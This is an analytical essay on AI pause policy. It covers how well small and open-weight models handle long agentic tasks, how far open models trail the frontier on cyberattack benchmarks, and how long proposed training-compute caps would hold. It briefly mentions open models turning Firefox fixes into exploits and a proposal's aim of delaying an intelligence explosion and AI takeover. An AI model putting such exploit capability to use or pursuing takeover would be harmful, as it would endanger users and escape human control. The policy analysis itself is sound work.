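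The saving came later, when DeepSeek-R1, trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, became the leading open model on WeirdML in January 2025. Neither it nor any other open model matched OpenAI's o1 in the 11 months after o1-preview appeared. This result and the longer lags on private benchmarks look more like slower catch-up than a lasting need for compute. But the comparison is between open models and closed ones, which may have had better training methods as well as more compute. A cleaner test would compare the WeirdML scores of models of different sizes with the same training data, post-training and allowance for reasoning.

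## Small models on long agentic tasks

Most benchmark questions need a single answer. An agent (a model that works through a job by calling tools and reacting to the results) may need hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil all the later ones. A capped developer's model could therefore match the paused frontier models on short questions and still fail at long jobs that they finish.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper listed on Nvidia's research site, calls a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. The comparisons below use a higher limit of about 32 billion total parameters, so they include Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b.

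Active parameters would be a misleading way to judge whether a model is small. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 32 billion parameters for each token, as many as the dense Qwen3-32B, but it has a trillion in total, as Willison noted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01. Anyone can download these models, but they aren't small, so their scores are weak evidence of what a small model can do.

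### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and any error ruins the job. Its chance of finishing n steps is then p^n. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to give the longest job a model can finish with success rate s:

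H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, H, the length of job a model can finish, is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles H. A test of 1,000 single-step questions couldn't reliably distinguish a model with 99% accuracy from one with 99.5%, even though the second could finish jobs twice as long.

The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake, but agents often do. For example, an agent that sees its code crash can rewrite it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its errors in time would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time, the same as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs nothing. Agents can't repair errors that nobody notices or steps that can't be undone.

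It also assumes that every step is equally risky, an assumption that METR's published time horizons don't fit well. If errors came at a constant rate, the task length a model completes 80% of the time would be about a third of the length it completes half the time. In METR's data, the ratio was 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for OpenAI's o3 and 12% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

Tasks of equal length probably differ a lot in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent given tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. For those tasks, whether the agent could do the job at all mattered more than how many chances it had to make a mistake.

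### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a long plan when it doesn't have to make the plan or remember any facts. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The experiment covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, none of which were allowed to reason before answering. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, although the experiment included at most four sizes per family.

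The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them as separate tasks, but they had trouble keeping track of the total while doing both.

Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, got worse when the history contained errors.

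Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Reasoning or step-by-step working also let all the Qwen and Gemma models handle two words per turn, which none of them managed without it. With ten words per turn, though, the larger models again lasted longer. Small models also improved when they saw only their most recent turns, but that works here because the task depends on nothing older than the last total. Majority voting over many answers hardly helped.

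Training compute also rose with model size, from about 9 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-4B to 6.9 × 10^24 for Qwen3-32B by the rule of thumb. Only the smallest of the four Qwen models tested would fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap, and it was one of the two models that made errors on the first step.

Training compute is far from the whole explanation. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 handled a list more than five times as long as Grok 4's, although outside estimates suggest it used around a fifth of the training compute.

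An agent with a calculator would do this job perfectly, so the result matters only if real work contains similar bookkeeping that a program can't take over. Sinha and colleagues think it does. They examined records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled the effect of a model's own earlier errors, though they admit that these judgements are subjective.

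### METR's readings for open-weight models

METR's tests are closer to real work. They consist mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. The table gives each open-weight model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completed with a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals where METR published them. It pairs each model with the closed model that had the nearest horizon, considering only closed models that set a record when they were released. The compute figures are the estimates from earlier sections.

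| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon | Nearest closed record-setter | Months behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2 min (1–5) | None close | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 5 min (2–11) | GPT-4, 5 min | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 18 min (9–35) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), 18 min | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 27 min (14–51) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), 29 min | 3 |
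| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 31 min (13–64) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), 29 min | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 3 × 10^24 for K2, plus later training | Just under an hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 54 min | 8 |

None of these is a small model, though the two Qwen models are much smaller than the rest. Both did worse on long tasks than their general scores suggest. Qwen2-72B was level with GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but had less than half its time horizon. Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly above GPT-4o on the index, but its time horizon was five minutes, compared with GPT-4o's nine. The intervals overlap in both cases, so this is only weak evidence that a model can match another on the index and still do worse on longer tasks.

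The DeepSeek and Kimi rows are more encouraging for capped developers. By outside estimates, all the models except Qwen2.5-72B used between 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and in that group the horizon rose from two minutes to nearly an hour in 17 months. Starting from Qwen2-72B may overstate the trend, since that model predates reasoning training. Measured from DeepSeek-V3 instead, the horizon still tripled in ten months, doubling about every six. Progress on long agentic tasks therefore didn't require larger training runs, at least over that period, though these developers had stronger closed models to learn from throughout.

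Kimi K2 Thinking was nevertheless well behind the best model of its month. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes), about three times Kimi K2 Thinking's. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* advertises 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, but that isn't a measure of time horizon. METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone, and a model can make hundreds of tool calls on a task that an expert would finish in half an hour.

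These horizon estimates are all rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. *How to game the METR plot* warns against comparing open and closed models from only 14 samples. The fit can also produce odd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none lasting two to four hours.

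METR also spent about a working day trying to get the best performance from each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some earlier models. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Its update log, whose latest entry is from May 2026, lists no new open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking.

louismegatron, a forum user, argues that Chinese open models can match the American leaders' horizons simply by running twice, at a lower total cost. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% success rate solves 75% of tasks in two attempts. But suppose it behaves as GPT-5 did, with a third of the tasks always solved, a third never solved and the rest a coin toss. Two attempts then solve 58%, and no number of attempts solves more than 67%.

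### Cyberattacks with many steps

The clearest comparison between short and long tasks comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post on its tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both are large, and V4-Pro's training run used well above what a 10^24 FLOP cap would allow.

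On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found that open models were six to ten months behind.

AISI also ran both models on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that hadn't been at the frontier for cyber work.

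Both open models fell further behind on longer tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard for it or because it loses track of a long plan, and only the second would mean that length itself is the problem.

Other measurements of the cyber lag are similar. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI says most of them test building exploits. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In the same study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's inference budget from two million tokens to ten million increased its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

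A lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels.

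These models can still do harm even though they are behind the frontier. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

The gap is largest on professional work with a strict pass mark. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of a scoring guide. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, compared with 0.4% for GLM-5.3 and none for Kimi K3. Such a high pass mark has much the same effect as compounding errors, because a model can get most of a tax return right and still fail. Scores near zero therefore don't measure how many months behind a model is. Surge AI also sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of it.

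### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues instead that most of an agent's steps are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form, calling a tool, or pulling a date from an email. A small model fine-tuned for one such step can do it as well as a large one, and running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

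This argument has some merit. Software that reads a model's output usually requires one fixed format, and a developer can cheaply train a small model to produce it every time. The developer can also use records of an agent's calls to a large model to train a small replacement for each step. The paper's best example is xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that, according to the paper, beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Large developers also target this market. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as designed for agentic workflows.

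However, the evidence cited in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* mostly concerns single skills, such as following an instruction or writing a piece of code. It doesn't establish that small models can finish long jobs, and the paper mostly doesn't claim that they can. For jobs that need general reasoning, it recommends a mixed system that uses small models by default and calls a large one when necessary. A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), reserves large models for the hardest cases, including reasoning over many linked facts, safety-critical judgement and combining very long texts. A capped developer would have the most trouble matching the paused frontier in much the same cases.

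Compounding errors also limit how much work a large model can delegate to a small one. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the large model gets 99.9% of them right. If it hands 90 routine steps to a small model that is right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing the job falls from 90% to 40%, unless something catches the errors. If fine-tuning brings the small model to 99.95% on those steps, the chance rises to about 95%, better than the large model alone. So the small model needs to be about as reliable as the large one on routine steps, which is a much higher standard than a typical benchmark score suggests.

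The word-adding experiment roughly tests how well a small model follows someone else's plan. Even when given the whole plan, the small models failed sooner than the large ones. But Sinha and colleagues made each model keep the running total in its own answers. A well-designed system would store the total in ordinary software, give the small model one short step at a time and check each result before continuing. The retrieval and addition results suggest that even small models would then do very well.

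Some jobs don't divide up like that. METR excludes work that people could trivially split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical multi-hour task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A large planner could keep that history and send out small pieces, but then it does the hard part itself, and its abilities limit which tasks the system can complete.

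Planning would be less of a problem for capped developers if they could still buy access to the paused frontier model. They could use it to plan and their own cheap models for the rest, though its owner could end their access. They would then need an older open-weight model or a planner trained under the cap.

### Long tasks under a cap

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow a sparse model shaped like Kimi K2, so it doesn't confine developers to small models. It isn't clear how well such a model would sustain its performance over a long task, because Sinha and colleagues varied size only among dense models.

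METR's measurements allow a rough estimate of how long followers would take to catch up with a paused frontier. Suppose the frontier had paused at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and followers using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per training run had kept doubling their time horizon about every six months. Starting from Kimi K2 Thinking's level, they would have needed about ten months to catch up. The uncertainty in METR's measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone widens that estimate to between just under three months and about 17. Cutting the followers' runs to 10^24 FLOP would add a year if efficiency improves 3× a year, or about six months if it improves 10× a year. This assumes that efficiency improves as fast on long tasks as it does elsewhere.

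Followers would need longer to catch up if the frontier paused at a more capable model. A 16-hour horizon, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable, is four doublings beyond one hour, or a little over two years at the same pace. Meanwhile, a 10^24 FLOP developer could build useful agents for routine office work, for software jobs that take a person up to about an hour, and for exploits that need to work only once. Its agents would probably struggle for much longer with a 20-hour network attack or a day of debugging. The two-year estimate may be too short, because followers would have no new closed models to learn from.

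## How long the proposed caps would hold

Four published proposals would cap the compute used in any training run, and the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. *How to Catch a GPU* lists them alongside four others that explain how to verify a cap but don't specify one.

The strictest proposed cap is in MIRI's draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10^27 FLOP.

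| Proposal | Cap on a training run (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring required above (FLOP) | Cap on processing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

A cap of 10^27 was above every training run with a published estimate as of September 2025. The largest, for Grok 4, was 5 × 10^26. If the paused frontier model had used that much, a follower with enough chips could legally repeat the run on the first day of the pause. Newer runs may be larger. At the growth rate of 5× a year since 2020, the largest run would have passed 10^27 around the end of 2025, but training compute grew little that year. The leading developers seldom disclose the size of their recent runs, so it is unclear whether the cap constrains anyone now.

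Miotti and colleagues' limit on processing speed would matter sooner. A cluster running at that limit, 10^19 operations a second, would perform only about 10^26 FLOP in four months and would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster could reach his cap of 10^27 FLOP in under four months.

The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers may exceed it, but they then have to assess risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to single out the largest models, because those models keep growing. A cap meant to hold capability down has to fall as algorithms improve.

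### The delay at a constant rate

The next table applies the basic formula to a paused frontier model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It omits the 10^27 FLOP caps because they exceed the frontier model's training compute, so there would be no gap to close.

| Yearly efficiency factor | What the rate stands for | Cap of 10^25 (50-fold gap) | Cap of 10^24 (500-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Small gains at fixed compute: Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms | 14.9 years | 23.7 years |
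| 3× | The older estimate for pre-training | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, which counts post-training | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 60× | Fast catch-up: Scher's headline figure | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |

The top row almost certainly overstates the delay, because 1.3× leaves out better data and post-training, which a capped developer could also use. With Patel and Han's figure of 1.57×, which includes public datasets, the two waits would be about 9 and 14 years. The bottom row probably understates the delay. Scher himself expected about 20× for the year after his analysis, which gives waits of 1.3 and 2.1 years.

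The table has no row for the view that developers with larger compute budgets keep their lead, because that view doesn't imply a particular rate of progress and mainly concerns who leads once training resumes.

Even the shorter waits are long compared with the time a pause would gain if only some countries took part. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

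Every entry in the table depends on the frontier model's compute, which outsiders can only estimate. If the true figure were 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the waits would grow by one year at 10× a year, about two years at 3× and almost nine at 1.3×. An estimate ten times too high would shorten them by the same amounts. A tenfold error therefore hardly matters if progress is fast, but if progress is slow it could be the difference between a cap lasting 15 years and 24. With a frontier of 5 × 10^27, even a 10^27 cap would leave a fivefold gap, which would take eight months to close at 10× a year or 18 months at 3×.

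The number of operations also doesn't measure how well the developer used them. If followers could already have matched Grok 4 with a 24th of its compute when it came out, as the comparison with Kimi K2.5 suggested, the 50-fold gap would effectively be about twofold. At 10× a year, a 10^25 cap would then delay followers by four months instead of 1.7 years, and a 10^24 cap would delay them by 1.3 years. To estimate how long its cap would last, a government would need to know how good the best model is for its compute, as well as how much compute it took.

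### How the MIRI draft allows for better algorithms

Scher and colleagues aim to prevent superintelligence, so they don't count it as a failure if a follower matches today's frontier. They set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, because they expected models trained with that much compute and mid-2025 methods to be safe, even if the methods improved somewhat.

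Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so the margin the caps leave is unknown. A year of algorithmic progress has already reduced that margin by a factor of three if progress is 3× a year, or ten if it is 10×.

The draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so developers couldn't escape the cap by moving compute out of pre-training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that they can't stop people from using these models, so they would instead limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model from before the agreement counts as post-training.

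That is half of what DeepSeek added to its models between May and December 2025, when it gained about four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The limit would therefore rule out some useful upgrades, at least if they were done in a single run. It would restrict distillation much less. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's answers took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a developer could do the same to an existing model without asking for permission.

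Developers need approval for any training run of 10^22 FLOP or more, which is about a week's work for 16 H100 chips. They must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. The coalition would also test the resulting models to learn how much developers can now do with a given amount of compute, and could lower the limits accordingly.

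The head of the coalition's technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. The two countries might have to agree to new limits often, because the 10^24 cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency improves to keep the same safety margin. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the cap would reach 10^22 after 4.2 years, and at 10× a year it would take two. A run that reached this lower cap would take a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. If the cap fell further, the coalition would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips.

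### Restricting research

To avoid this, the draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for spreading a training run across small clusters, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Besides steady progress, Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump might come with little warning. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need so little compute that it would fall under any cap.

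They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms can raise capability even if compute stays fixed. Forethought's argument that a hard cap leaves less need to police research partly answers them, but how well it does so depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 1.3× a year, the 10^24 cap would last more than two decades without any research ban. At 3×, it would last less than six years, while the draft aims for a halt of decades if necessary. Progress would have to stay below about 1.36× a year for a 500-fold gap to last 20 years. Even a remarkably successful ban that cut the rate from 10× to 3× would add only three years.

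Scher and colleagues argue that enforcing such a ban would require watching relatively few people. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and suggest that a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers would get asylum and money. But Scher's team concedes in the draft that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Barnett, a co-author, points out elsewhere that researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps foreign inspectors out of its military data centres may keep them out of its classified research too, so its rivals could not be sure it had no secret programme.

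The legal objection is hard to judge in advance. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person. Courts haven't settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. Biologists restricted their own research voluntarily at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues present these cases as evidence that governments and scientists can adopt such rules, but say this doesn't show the rules would work for AI.

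Some people fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Supporters reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Shared international control and narrowly written powers would reduce the risk of abuse. This argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but those who think it is far off, or impossible with present methods, have much less reason to accept the surveillance.

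### If progress slows during the pause

Efficiency might improve more slowly as a pause goes on, both because of a research ban and because followers would run out of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, followers now also benefit from methods the leaders have already proved, and from training on the same practice tasks and specialised datasets at lower cost. They would keep what they had already learned from the leaders but pick up less each year, so efficiency gains seem more likely to slow gradually than to drop suddenly.

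Suppose the rate starts at g and its logarithm halves every year, declining smoothly. From 10×, progress would be running at 3.2× a year after one year and 1.8× after two. The total gain after t years is:

gain = g^((1 − 2^(−t)) / ln 2)

As t grows, the gain approaches but never exceeds g^(1/ln 2), or about g^1.44. For a starting rate of 10×, that ceiling is about 28-fold. The similar example in the opening section had a ceiling of 100-fold because the 10× rate lasted a full year before dropping. The table also shows a slower decline, in which the logarithm of the rate takes two years to halve.

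| Rate at the start | Time for its logarithm to halve | Ceiling on the total gain | Cap of 10^25 (50-fold gap) | Cap of 10^24 (500-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 year | 5× | Never closes | Never closes |
| 3× | 2 years | 24× | Never closes | Never closes |
| 10× | 1 year | 28× | Never closes | Never closes |
| 10× | 2 years | 770× | 2.6 years | 7.9 years |
| 60× | 1 year | 370× | 1.6 years | Never closes |
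| 60× | 2 years | 135,000× | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

With a decline this steep, even Scher's 60× wouldn't let a follower close the 500-fold gap. A gap eventually closes only if the time it takes for the rate of progress to halve is more than about 0.7 times the time the gap would take to close at a constant rate. At a constant 10× a year, the 500-fold gap would close in 2.7 years, so a rate that starts at 10× a year would have to take at least 1.9 years to halve.

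Nobody has measured how quickly progress would decline, or whether it would. AI systems that do research could speed it up instead. Early in a pause, it would also be hard to tell whether progress was slowing. After six months, a steady rate of 10× a year gives a 3.2-fold gain, and one that halves every year gives 2.6-fold. Compute estimates for individual models are often wrong by more than this difference. After a year the difference is clearer, at 10-fold against 5.3-fold, but under a 10^25 cap a follower making steady progress would by then be more than halfway to the frontier.

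### Hidden chips and other kinds of limit

The estimates so far assume that the follower obeys the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites and other methods would find most undisguised facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. They could repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, even without better algorithms. If a state hid that many chips, a cap could fail sooner than most of the table's entries suggest.

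Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building the limit into the chips, which would stop automatically when they reached it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a 10^24 cap would stop holding at about the time the fastest version of this schedule finished.

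In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a more drastic measure, a "hardwired pause" that would stop production of chips that can train models. Factories would switch to chips that can run approved models but aren't practical for training, and owners would gradually retire their old training chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, one of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggests a pause of perhaps ten years. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article by members of the group, says the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

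That condition matters a lot. The article argues that cheating would be easy to notice, because training a model well beyond the present frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Suppose it takes 300,000 chips today. After ten years of progress at 1.3× a year, the same run would need about 22,000, which is still hard to hide. At 3× a year, it would need about five. The caps could therefore plausibly hold for a decade only if efficiency improves slowly or the pause itself slows it down. Progress beyond the frontier may well be slower than progress in catching up to it, which helps the proposal, but even 3× a year would be too fast.

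Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by one year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to prepare a stricter agreement. Their cap would restrict experiments as well as final training runs, so it should slow algorithmic progress in a way that a cap on single runs doesn't.

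At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Better algorithms don't weaken such a limit, since a model that is too capable breaks the rule however little compute it took. But post-training can raise a model's scores on practical tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity would miss much of that improvement, so the limit would depend mostly on the other tests OpenAI wants to use alongside it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they settled on compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.
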